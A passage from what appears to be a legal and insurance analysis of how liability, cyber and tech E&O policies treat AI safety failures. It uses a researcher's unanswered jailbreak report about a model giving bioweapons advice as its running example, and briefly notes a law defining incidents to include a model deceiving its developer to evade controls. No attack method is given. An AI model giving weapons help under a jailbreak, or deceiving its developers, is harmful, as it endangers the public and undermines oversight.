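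The integrator's policy may not contain CL 370, since published examples come mainly from marine and transport insurance. The Swedish insurer Moderna Försäkringar includes the clause in its transport conditions. The *Bio-chemical risks inclusion clause 2021* (2021) from Standard Club, a shipowners' mutual, restores some of the cover that similar wording removes. EFU Insurance's *U.S.A. & Canada Endorsement*, a version of the clause for those two countries, allows for the possibility that local law makes part of it unenforceable. By contrast, none of the 21 exclusions in Embroker's combined technology and cyber form names chemical or biological weapons.

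Other insurers may word their exclusions differently to the same effect. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP report that most traditional property and casualty policies exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear losses or heavily cap them. If a cyber or tech E&O policy already excludes injury, a weapons exclusion would mostly remove cover for financial claims like the university's.

### War and state-backed attacks

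Insurers began excluding war because it can damage too much insured property at once. War exclusions seldom apply to an attack by an individual or a small group. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association* (2022) notes that an American appeals court refused to apply one to the actions of Hamas because Hamas was not a sovereign state.

Older wording also fits state-sponsored hacking poorly. In the Merck litigation over NotPetya, the trial court held that an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" did not apply because the attack was not traditional warfare. The law firm Kennedys disagrees in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, arguing that the court ignored the word "hostile". Kennedys has a point about the wording, but an insurer could have excluded malware explicitly.

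Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks unless it agrees otherwise, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). The model clauses differ a lot in how much cover they remove.

Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) excludes any loss "arising from a cyber operation". Under the clause, a cyber operation is a state's use of a computer system to disrupt another system, or to copy, remove or manipulate information in a computer system. If a foreign intelligence service jailbroke the integrator's assistant to get advice on a pathogen, the insurer could argue that the service copied information from a computer system. The integrator could reply that the model composed a new answer and nobody copied a stored file. The exclusion would clearly apply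 if the service instead used the jailbreak to run destructive code on the host's servers.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) excludes much less. It applies to a cyber operation that is part of a war or immediate preparation for one, or that has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security, defence or essential services. Health care is an essential service, so an insurer might try to use the exclusion after a biological attack that overwhelmed hospitals. But the cyber operation itself must cause the impact, and a jailbreak doesn't disable a hospital. The insurer would have to treat the jailbreak and the attack as one operation, which the definition doesn't support very well.

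Both clauses exclude loss "directly or indirectly arising from" war but only loss "arising from" a cyber operation. A policyholder could argue that this difference means a cyber operation must be more closely connected to the loss than a war would have to be for the exclusion to apply.

The insurer also has to prove that a state was responsible. Under both clauses, an official attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is located can count as evidence, but a government might take months to make one. Kimi's Chinese origin wouldn't prove Chinese state involvement in a jailbreak, because the definition depends on who used a computer system, not who trained the model.

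Blaming a state for an attack can also remove terrorism cover. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the British government concluded that the Russian state was responsible and did not designate the attack as terrorism. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP say that terrorism policies therefore did not respond. Ordinary business interruption policies didn't help most local firms either, because the policies largely required physical damage to the insured property.

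### Terrorism and the federal backstop

Embroker excludes claims "arising from" terrorism but makes an exception for cyber terrorism, which it defines as "disruptive activities or an explicit attack on a Computer System" by someone with an ideological, religious, political or similar motive. A jailbreaker planning a political attack could fit that definition by prompting the integrator's assistant. The integrator would then argue that the exception restores cover for everything that followed.

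The insurer would reply that the cyber terrorism ended when the attacker left the computer, and that the injuries arose from releasing a pathogen. I think most courts would agree, but the integrator could also argue that "on a Computer System" modifies only "explicit attack", so any politically motivated disruption, including a biological attack, is cyber terrorism. That reading would leave the terrorism exclusion with almost nothing to exclude, which is a good reason to reject it. Neither argument helps a company whose attacker had a purely personal motive, but that company may not need one, because such an attack might not be terrorism.

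American law requires some insurers to offer terrorism cover. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must make it available, although customers need not buy it, and that the Treasury covers part of the insurers' losses after an attack. The Treasury first has to certify the attack as terrorism. If an insurer's eligible losses are *E* and its deductible is *D*, the government's share is generally

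0.8 × max(0, *E* − *D*),

provided that losses across the industry are large enough to activate the programme. An insurer with a $100 million deductible and $600 million of eligible losses would receive $400 million and bear $200 million itself. The programme caps annual payments by insurers and the government together at $100 billion.

That money would probably not reach the integrator's victims. Geneva Association and IFTRIP found that the programme covers biological terrorism only where the original policy doesn't exclude it. The government reimburses insurers for what they owe, so it pays nothing when a valid exclusion applies. PropertyCasualty360's *Exclusion of Certified Nuclear, Biological, Chemical or Radiological Acts of Terrorism* (2025) describes a standard endorsement that insurers can use to add such an exclusion to general liability and products liability policies. Professional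 liability insurance has been outside the programme since 2005, which probably rules out a standalone tech E&O policy. Standalone cyber policies can qualify, but the injury exclusion would normally defeat an injured person's claim.

Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state laws generally prevent insurers from excluding biological terrorism from this coverage. Someone infected at work could receive benefits without proving anyone was careless. But the insurer that pays can often sue a third party to recover the money, and the integrator would be an obvious target. An insurer with federal support could then bring a claim against the integrator that the integrator's own insurers exclude.

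Other countries' schemes wouldn't necessarily provide better cover. Britain's Pool Re covers property damage and business interruption from biological terrorism, but not liability to third parties. The Dutch pool covers some liability claims, but not claims against the terrorist.

The American programme currently expires on 31 December 2027. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it through 2034. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions still differed on key thresholds the next day (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate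 differences await resolution*).

The expiry date could affect policies that an integrator buys in 2027. When the programme briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed with regulators took effect automatically and without notice to policyholders, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. In *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from Congressman Flood's office, the bill's sponsor notes that the programme has never had to pay a claim, so nobody has seen how it would handle a biological attack.

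### The policyholder's crime and the user's

Insurers exclude a policyholder's crimes because covering them would encourage people to commit them. Embroker's exclusion applies to "deliberate, dishonest, fraudulent or criminal acts by You". An attacker who buys the integrator's assistant is a customer, not "You", so the attacker's crime doesn't trigger the exclusion. A policy that excluded all claims arising out of criminal acts, whoever committed them, would be much worse for the integrator. The apartment owner in *Mount Vernon* lost coverage because of an assault someone else committed.

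The word "deliberate" could cause trouble if a court read it alone. Selling the assistant is deliberate, and so is publishing model weights. Almost every business decision is. A court would more likely read the word together with "dishonest, fraudulent or criminal" and confine it to conduct of that sort. An integrator that knowingly switched off its biology filter to please a customer would be in more danger, particularly if it told other customers that the filter was on. (Exclusions that depend on a warning the company had already received raise separate questions.)

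Under Embroker's terms, the insurer pays to defend a policyholder accused of misconduct until a final judgment establishes it. If that happens, the policyholder must repay the defence costs. If the integrator settles without any court or regulator finding misconduct, the insurer will find it difficult to rely on the exclusion.

Severability protects one insured from losing cover because of what another did. Suppose an engineer at the integrator secretly sells a terrorist unrestricted access to the assistant, and the victims sue the engineer, the chief executive and the company. Embroker applies the exclusion only to an insured that a court or regulator finds to have committed the misconduct, so the engineer could lose cover while the chief executive and the company keep theirs. Some other policies attribute a senior officer's conduct to the company, so under those the company might also lose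 cover if the chief executive sold the access.

Severability would not protect any of them from an injury or weapons exclusion, even a chief executive who did nothing wrong, because those exclusions depend on what happened to the victims.

### Generative AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional endorsements in January 2026 that exclude generative AI risks, each with a different scope. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* summarises the general liability exclusion as removing cover for injury and damage "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI".

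| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes when generative AI is involved | Would it bar a claim by someone injured in an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Probably |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | No |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products liability | Bodily injury and property damage | Probably |

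CG 40 47 is the most important for the integrator because cyber and tech E&O insurers often exclude injury on the assumption that general liability will cover it. If the general liability insurer excludes it too, the integrator can have three policies and no cover for an injured person's claim, even though each insurer's decision may be sensible for its own product. Fenwick describes exclusions that "stack" across policies in this way.

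General liability cover was uncertain even before the endorsements. The insurer might have disputed whether the attack was an accident from the integrator's point of view, and many policies for technology firms already exclude professional services. The integrator might have won a dispute on those grounds, but it will probably lose one over the endorsement.

The integrator would still have one argument for coverage, based on causation. Its best defence against the injured person is that the attacker could have succeeded without the assistant. If that is true, the injuries arguably didn't arise out of generative AI, and CG 40 47 shouldn't apply. But an insurer's duty to defend usually depends on what the claimant alleges, and the claimant will certainly allege that the assistant made a difference. The integrator might therefore have to pay for its own defence, even if it then proves that the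 exclusion shouldn't have applied.

CG 40 47 could also interfere with the limited injury cover in a tech E&O policy. Embroker's injury cover requires that no other insurance applies, which the endorsement makes easier to show. But the integrator must also keep a general liability policy with "express coverage for Bodily Injury and Property Damage". The insurer might argue that a policy without cover for AI injuries doesn't meet this condition. The integrator would answer that its policy still covers ordinary injuries, such as a visitor's fall. That reading seems better, since the condition doesn't require cover for every kind of injury, but the integrator should ask Embroker to confirm it before renewing.

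The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes research by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, who read forms that insurers filed with state regulators. Berkley's exclusion covers using, developing or deploying AI, generating content with it, dealing with AI vendors, training employees, and making public statements about AI. It also covers internal policies and compliance with AI regulation. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkley and some other insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers liability policies.

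The two exclusions differ most in their effect on the laboratory's claim. CG 40 47 removes coverage for certain injuries and damage, so it has little effect on a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover. Berkley's exclusion has no such limit, so if the integrator's tech E&O policy contained it, the insurer could refuse the laboratory's claim, even though the policy is meant to cover a paying customer's financial loss from a defective product. A claim that the company had no procedure for answering security researchers would probably fall under the part of Berkley's exclusion about internal policies.

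For a company that sells only AI products, such an exclusion could remove cover for nearly everything it wanted to insure. The company might argue that the cover is illusory, meaning that it pays a premium for almost nothing. That argument would be weaker for a company with a large ordinary software business, because its policy would still be worth something. PYMNTS notes that courts have not settled how broadly these exclusions apply.

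### Three events compared

The ratings in the table apply if the policy contains the exclusion and the event has triggered the policy. In the research finding scenario, the only cost is investigating the report. In the customer's loss scenario, a laboratory suspends work, but nobody is hurt and nothing is contaminated. "Clear" means the exclusion would very likely remove cover, "arguable" means the insurer has a reasonable case for applying it, and "unlikely" means the insurer's case would probably fail.

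| Exclusion | Research finding only | Customer's financial loss | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Unlikely | Unlikely | Clear |
| Property damage | Unlikely | Arguable if the customer lost the use of its rooms | Clear for contaminated property |
| Biological weapons (CL 370) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Clear |
| State-backed cyber operation (Lloyd's No. 1) | Unlikely | Arguable if a state was behind the jailbreak | Arguable if a state was behind the jailbreak |
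| Terrorism (Embroker) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Clear if the motive was political, despite the cyber-terrorism exception |
| Certified biological terrorism (CG 21 84) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Clear once the Treasury certifies the attack |
| Policyholder's own crime | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Generative AI (CG 40 47) | Unlikely | Arguable if loss of use counts as property damage | Clear if the model contributed |
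| Any use of AI (Berkley) | Clear | Clear | Clear |

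## What an unanswered warning does to cover

A company can sell a flawed product for years without harming its insurance, because liability policies exist largely to cover mistakes the policyholder hasn't noticed. A warning changes that, because insurers set their prices on the assumption that the buyer doesn't know a particular claim is coming. A buyer who does know could pay too little to insure a probable loss. If Moonshot and an integrator using Kimi had both renewed their policies on 1 September, Moonshot would have been in the worse position, because only Moonshot had received Mindgard's email.

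### Five rules about what a company knew or promised

Some claims-made policies require the policyholder to notify the insurer of a claim in writing before the policy period ends, according to Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Standard Cyber Proposal Form*. Corvus Insurance requires this for third-party claims, though an extended reporting period may allow more time. American courts usually enforce such a deadline even if the late notice did not harm the insurer.

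The reporting deadline applies only to claims, and an email that demands nothing usually isn't a claim. The hospital group Cottage Health reported a data breach to its insurer in December 2013. According to Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), the insurer answered that its liability cover did not yet apply, because Cottage had received no demand for damages and no notice of a possible fine. So a developer that ignores a researcher's email usually hasn't missed the deadline yet.

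It may, however, have missed the chance to give notice of circumstances. Under a typical clause, the policyholder can send the insurer details, during the policy period, of facts that could reasonably be expected to lead to a claim, and the insurer then treats any resulting claim as if it had been made on the day of the notice. American forms usually make this notice optional, but some English policies require it.

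Corvus Insurance's prior-knowledge exclusion removes cover for a circumstance that began before the policy "if at the inception date the Control Group knew" that it could lead to a claim. The control group is a short list of senior people, usually defined in the policy. The same clause excludes circumstances that the policyholder has already notified to a previous insurer, so that two insurers don't cover the same problem.

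Misstatement concerns what the company told the insurer before the policy began. In its short proposal form, Chubb asks whether the applicant has "become aware of any matter that could lead to a claim" in the last three years. Cottage's policy was "null and void" if the application contained a misrepresentation or omission that materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk. The insurer's remedy is rescission, which cancels the policy from its first day and normally requires the insurer to refund the premium.

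Some policies exclude losses from a failure to maintain stated security standards. Cottage's insurer excluded loss arising from any failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in the application. A company can trigger this exclusion even if every answer was true when it signed the application.

### A policy that renews on 1 September

Suppose a developer that hosts its own model receives a jailbreak report, with the same dates as in the Kimi case. The researcher emails the developer on 27 July, the developer's claims-made policy expires at the end of August, and a new insurer takes over on 1 September. The researcher publishes on 12 September. In November a customer sues for $2 million, saying that someone used the same jailbreak on its account in late August. Assume that both policies would otherwise cover the suit.

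| What the developer did | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gave notice of circumstances in August | Covers the suit, if the report counts as a circumstance | Excludes it, as a matter already notified |
| Gave no notice, and faced no question about known problems at renewal | Does not respond, because the customer sued after it expired | Covers the suit unless the prior-knowledge exclusion applies |
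| Mentioned the report only on the renewal form | Probably does not respond | Probably excludes the report by name |
| Gave no notice and denied knowing of any problem | Does not respond | The insurer may rescind the whole policy |

Giving notice in August is clearly the best choice. It also keeps the suit under the older policy's wording, which helps if the new policy contains an AI exclusion. But the developer has only 35 days between the email and the end of August. A company that takes 47 days to react, as Moonshot did at least until Mindgard published, misses that deadline however well it handles the report afterwards.

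A developer that first discloses a problem on its renewal form has not necessarily given notice under its current policy. American courts have often refused to treat such a disclosure as notice, even where the same insurer issued both policies. The developer should send a separate letter to the claims address in the current policy. If it stays with the same insurer, it should also look for a continuity clause, which may preserve cover for a problem it should have reported a year earlier.

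A false denial can cost the developer far more than the lawsuit. If the insurer rescinds the policy after an unrelated ransomware attack in December, the developer has no cover for that attack either. State laws differ on whether the insurer must prove intent to deceive or only that the truth would have mattered to it.

English law is less drastic when the misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have accepted the risk at a higher price can reduce each payment to

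covered amount × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged).

If the insurer charged £60,000 and would have charged £80,000 had it known of the email, it pays 75% of a covered claim. If it would have refused the business, it can avoid the policy but must return the premium unless the misstatement was deliberate or reckless.

### Whether a jailbreak report counts as a circumstance

Developers receive many jailbreak reports, most of which lead to nothing. If a developer receives 500 a year and one eventually produces a claim, the average report has a 0.2% chance of producing one. The developer could reasonably say that it does not expect a claim from any particular report, and that an insurer would not want to be notified of all 500.

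Mindgard's report was unusual, though. It came from a security firm that might well publish its findings, and besides the weapons advice, it raised the possibility that attackers could run code on Moonshot's systems, a kind of problem customers do sue over. But Mindgard had tested the models itself and had not identified an injured person or a customer with a loss.

The answer depends heavily on how the policy describes the chance of a claim. In *Jacobs v Coster* (2000), which concerned a customer's fall at a petrol station, the English Court of Appeal held that an event is "likely" to give rise to a claim only if a claim is more probable than not. The July email almost certainly fails that test, but it probably qualifies if the policy requires only that a claim "could" or "may" follow.

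Corvus Insurance's exclusion seems to use both the "could" and the "likely" tests. It refers to circumstances that "could result in as likely to form the basis for a Claim", which looks like two drafts joined together. A court that read the ambiguity against the insurer would apply the "likely" test, and the developer would probably keep its cover.

A developer that gave notice in August will argue that the report was serious, while its old insurer may call it routine. A developer that gave no notice will call the report routine, while its new insurer will say that any competent company would have expected a lawsuit. An internal message from July may be the most useful evidence. If the developer gave no notice, a message like "Another jailbreak, add it to the list" would help its case, while one like "legal needs to see this today" would hurt it badly.

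Giving notice is cheap, so a developer shouldn't wait until a claim is probable. If a claim could cost $2 million, a 2% chance of one has an expected cost of $40,000, far more than a lawyer charges for a letter. At 0.2% the expected cost is $4,000, and the decision is much closer once the developer allows for a harder renewal negotiation. Sending the insurer a spreadsheet of all 500 reports would cost less per report, but it might not count as notice, because notice clauses usually require details of the error and the harm that might result.

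### An email in a general inbox

A researcher may write to a general email address because no other is available. If nobody reads the message before 1 September, or a support agent closes it without telling anyone, the company may not count as knowing about the warning for insurance purposes.

Corvus Insurance's wording refers to the control group's knowledge, and the support agent isn't a member of that group, so the developer's case is straightforward. The insurer would point to the words "could have reasonably expected" later in the clause and argue that senior managers would have expected a claim if they had arranged for someone to read the inbox. That stretches the wording, because what people could have expected normally means what they could have inferred from facts they had, and these managers had none. The insurer's argument is much stronger if a manager knew that security reports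 were piling up unread and chose not to look.

A company applying for insurance may have a duty to check for warnings. Chubb asks for a declaration covering matters the applicant knows "or ought to know", and Cottage signed a warranty that its answers were true "after inquiry". Under the Insurance Act 2015, a company knows mainly what its senior management and the people who arrange its insurance know, but it also ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal. An address the company publishes for security reports is an obvious place to search, while a general sales inbox is less obvious, at least if the company offers researchers a better address.

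A developer with an unread warning email might escape the prior-knowledge exclusion but still face a dispute over its insurance application, even though both issues concern the same email and date. A chief executive who signs the application form without asking the safety team about open reports risks such a dispute.

First-party cover can leave a company worse off if a senior manager read the warning than if none did. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022) covers response costs for an incident "first discovered by any Control Group member during the Policy Period". If senior managers first hear of a problem when a journalist calls in September, they discover it under the new policy and can still report it in time. If one of them had read the email in July and done nothing, the discovery would fall under the old policy, and by September the company would probably have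 lost cover for those costs.

### Travelers and the missing authentication

The first of two often-cited American cases concerned a plain statement of fact. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers that began on 4 April 2022. Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, gives its limit as $1 million. In its application and a separate attestation, ICS stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The chief executive signed both documents, according to H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter from a health-sector security group.

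Ransomware hit ICS in May. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) quotes Travelers' court filing of 6 July, which alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" and not the server or anything else. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known this, and asked the court to rescind it. ICS had disclosed a December 2020 ransomware attack and told Travelers that it had since improved its security, but Travelers still alleged that ICS had described those improvements wrongly.

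The case ended seven weeks later without a contested ruling. On 26 August the parties jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from inception, which left ICS without cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own legal costs. The outcome shows what an insurer can obtain when the facts look bad for the policyholder, but it doesn't bind any other court.

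The case applies poorly to questions about how well a model's safeguards work. An investigator can check whether a server requires a second proof of identity. But if a developer says it trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, a successful jailbreak doesn't make that statement false, because it describes the training, not the result. The case applies much better to questions about procedure. If a developer says it reviews every outside safety report within five working days, an email left unanswered since July is as easy to check as a missing login control.

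### Cottage Health and the controls that weren't there

Cottage Health's dispute with Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA, was about security practices Cottage had promised to follow. The policy began on 1 October 2013. A class action alleged that between 8 October and 2 December that year, anyone on the internet could reach the records of about 32,500 patients. Columbia blamed a server setting that allowed anonymous access.

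Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the class action, more than $168,000 in defence costs and more than $860,000 for the response to the breach, about $5.15 million in total. It paid under a reservation of rights, which kept open its right to demand the money back, and it then did so. In a self-assessment, Cottage had answered "yes" to questions such as whether it replaced factory default settings and installed security patches within 30 days. Columbia alleged that the default settings had been in place since the server's operating system was installed, and that some of the software was too old for patches to exist.

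Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2015) relied heavily on the exclusion for failing to follow minimum required practices. As Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Devil Is in the Details of Cyber* points out, the insurer did not allege that Cottage had acted wilfully or recklessly. The exclusion required neither, which makes it a severe term in a policy meant to cover careless security, since data breaches often happen when somebody fails to maintain a control.

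A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2015 without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) called the dismissal a victory for policyholders that left the central issue open. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May, also asking to rescind the policy. The court then paused the new suit in favour of a parallel case in state court. Columbia appealed, and *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017) reports its argument. The two sides were still disputing the pause that September, according to *Insurer court erred in abdicating its duty to exercise and retain jurisdiction* (Mealey's, 2017).

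Cottage told its insurer about the breach on 3 December 2013, a day after the alleged exposure ended. Prompt notice did not prevent the dispute, because it cannot correct an earlier answer on an application.

A similar exclusion could leave an AI developer without coverage. Suppose the developer's application describes a team that reviews outside safety reports, but the company dissolves the team in June to save money. The insurer could argue that the customer's November suit arises from a failure to maintain that control. The developer would have a better answer if the team still existed and one employee had overlooked the email, because Cottage's policy made an exception for an insured person's "negligent circumvention of controls". That phrase arguably covers an employee who skips a required step, but not a company that has nobody to perform it.

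An integrator should also look at the questions about suppliers. Cottage had said that every year it audited the outside companies holding its sensitive information, and that it required them to have enough money or insurance to cover a breach. Columbia alleged that the supplier involved had neither the money nor the insurance. An integrator that runs Kimi's weights on its own servers does not entrust information to Moonshot, so it could answer that question honestly. One that sends customers' prompts to Moonshot's service would have to say when it last audited Moonshot.

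Policyholders can negotiate these terms. In *Cyber insurer seeks to void data breach coverage because of purported misstatements*, Buchanan suggests deleting or softening the exclusion and allowing rescission only for intentional misrepresentation. An AI developer has more reason than most policyholders to insist on these changes, since it will replace its models and filters several times during a policy year. An endorsement to Cottage's policy allowed replacement controls that were "at least as effective", but a developer may find it hard to prove that a new model's refusals meet that standard against every kind of attack.

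### A refusal rate on the application

Moonshot defended its product by citing a "high refusal rate" in its email to Mindgard. If a company made the same claim on an insurance application, the insurer could check it after a loss.

The statement is true as a report of test results if the company ran the tests and most requests failed, but it can still mislead. Suppose a developer tests 2,000 prohibited requests and the model refuses 1,980 of them, or 99%. A researcher then finds 20 jailbreaks that work. Adding these to the total lowers the rate only to 98%, so the developer could disclose the new figure and tell the insurer almost nothing about what the researcher found. If the application asks about known weaknesses, leaving out the researcher's report is a more serious problem than overstating the refusal rate by one percentage point.

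The developer could argue that the omission was immaterial, because insurers already know that every model can be jailbroken. That argument is reasonable for a routine jailbreak report, but weaker for a report that attackers may be able to run code on the developer's servers, which most cyber insurers would want to investigate before quoting a price.

Promising future performance in an insurance application is riskier than reporting a past measurement. If the application states that the model refuses 99% of prohibited requests, and the policy requires the company to maintain the controls it described, an update that lowers the rate to 97% could give the insurer an argument against paying. A careful applicant would describe the result as a measurement, give the test date, model version and types of request, and attach any serious outside report that contradicts it.

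### What the silence adds to the lawsuit

Delay also strengthens the customer's case against the developer. Before the email, the customer has to show that a careful developer would have found the jailbreak. Afterwards, it can ask why nobody acted on a report that someone else had researched and sent for free, and that took almost no effort to read.

The developer's silence matters only for harm that a reply could have prevented. If a competent team would have needed 14 days to add a filter, the developer could have protected its hosted service by 10 August. A customer whose account was misused in late August can blame the delay, but one harmed on 1 August probably cannot, and neither can someone harmed by an attacker running weights downloaded before the warning.

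A court might go further and find the developer reckless. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant is reckless if it knows of the risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and the burden of taking the precaution is so slight compared with the risk that omitting it shows indifference. An executive who read the warning about bioweapons advice and code execution and told staff not to reply would be at serious risk of being found reckless. An email that went to a spam folder shows poor organisation but not indifference. The follow-up a week later makes an innocent explanation less convincing, though it may have gone to the same folder.

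Recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the defendant. Cottage's policy covered punitive damages where the law allowed, but California and New York generally do not permit insurance for them. The developer's insurance might then cover the customer's $2 million loss but not a larger punitive award.

The developer can't give the jury one explanation and the insurer another, because the insurer will follow the customer's lawsuit closely. Saying that nobody senior saw the email helps against the prior-knowledge exclusion and a finding of recklessness, but it comes close to admitting negligence. If the developer says instead that its experts read the email and thought it was routine, it has a better answer to negligence but concedes that the company knew.

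### Duties to answer a safety report

Under the established practice of coordinated disclosure, a security researcher reports a flaw to the software company privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, set out how companies should receive and handle these reports. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that helps coordinate disclosures, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the company. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. Mindgard published after 47 days, which is short by Google's standard but ordinary by CERT's, particularly when the company hasn't answered.

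A customer could cite these customs as evidence of reasonable care. The developer might object that the customs apply to bugs with a definite fix, while nobody knows how to make a model refuse every time. That objection could justify a slow fix, but it would not explain a failure to acknowledge the email.

The new AI laws mostly require developers to report actual harm or something close to it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls outside a test. A researcher's successful jailbreak that hurt nobody would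 not usually qualify.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences, such as death or serious harm to health. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. A provider that left a bioweapons report unread would struggle to show that it was managing such risks.

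The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the subject of Mindgard's email. Since 11 September 2026, the day before Mindgard published, makers of software and connected devices have had to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A researcher's test does not count as an attack. From December 2027, the Act will also require makers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports.

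China's rules may be the strictest that apply to Moonshot. Regulations from 2021 require providers of network products to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and to notify the industry ministry within two days of learning of a vulnerability. Bad advice from a model may not count as a vulnerability under these rules, but a way to run code on the provider's computers plausibly does. A developer subject to the rules would need someone checking for reports long before its insurance came up for renewal.

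## How insurers are treating AI safety failures

Some insurers now exclude AI losses, a few sell policies designed to cover them, and most use policy wording that doesn't mention AI. An insurer may do more than one of these, for example by excluding AI from its general liability policies while leaving its cyber policies unchanged.

### What RAND found in insurers' filings

Romanosky and Robinson of RAND published their study of insurers' filings, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 September 2026. According to Hinton, they also used databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws. They sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those that are silent on them.

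Some insurers exclude AI losses, including W. R. Berkley and any insurer that adopts ISO's generative AI endorsements. More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use ISO's standard forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have added these optional exclusions. Other insurers cover some AI losses, including Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and the specialist firms Armilla and AIUC. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI. Romanosky and Robinson conclude that this silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely.

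Leung and colleagues identified the silent group by elimination, after finding no standalone AI policy among the filings in the "admitted" market, where insurers hold a state licence and generally file their forms. Specialist insurers often sell through the surplus lines market instead, where they cover risks that licensed insurers decline and mostly don't have to file forms. They note that several AI policies are surplus lines products. The filings are therefore better evidence of which insurers exclude AI than of which cover it.

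Romanosky and Robinson also counted lawsuits and incidents involving generative AI. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. The remaining 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents covered all other kinds of harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) points out that companies that use AI rather than develop it barely appear in the data.

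An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a company and at what price, would learn little from these counts about the integrator's laboratory assistant, because incidents mostly enter such databases through news coverage or voluntary reports. News outlets are likely to cover a deepfake of a politician, but not an integrator quietly compensating a laboratory.

### How much AI exposure is silent

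*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, has promoted the estimate. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, and PYMNTS, in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, both present it as a finding of the AIUC study.

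Trout and colleagues cite a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of their co-authors, for this share and did not measure it themselves. Calculating it requires deciding whether "exposure" means premiums, policy limits or expected losses, and each could give a different answer. The general claim is plausible, because few companies have bought AI-specific policies, but the press has reported the number with more confidence than it deserves.

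AIUC has a commercial interest, since it sells the specialist cover that the report recommends. PYMNTS reports that some industry figures think the warnings are overblown and part of a sales campaign. RAND's research is not wholly independent confirmation, because Romanosky also co-wrote the AIUC report.

The report's evidence that underwriters are too relaxed is suggestive but weak. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues treat the gap as a warning sign, but a company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without having a mature system for governing agents. They also acknowledge that underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run companies.

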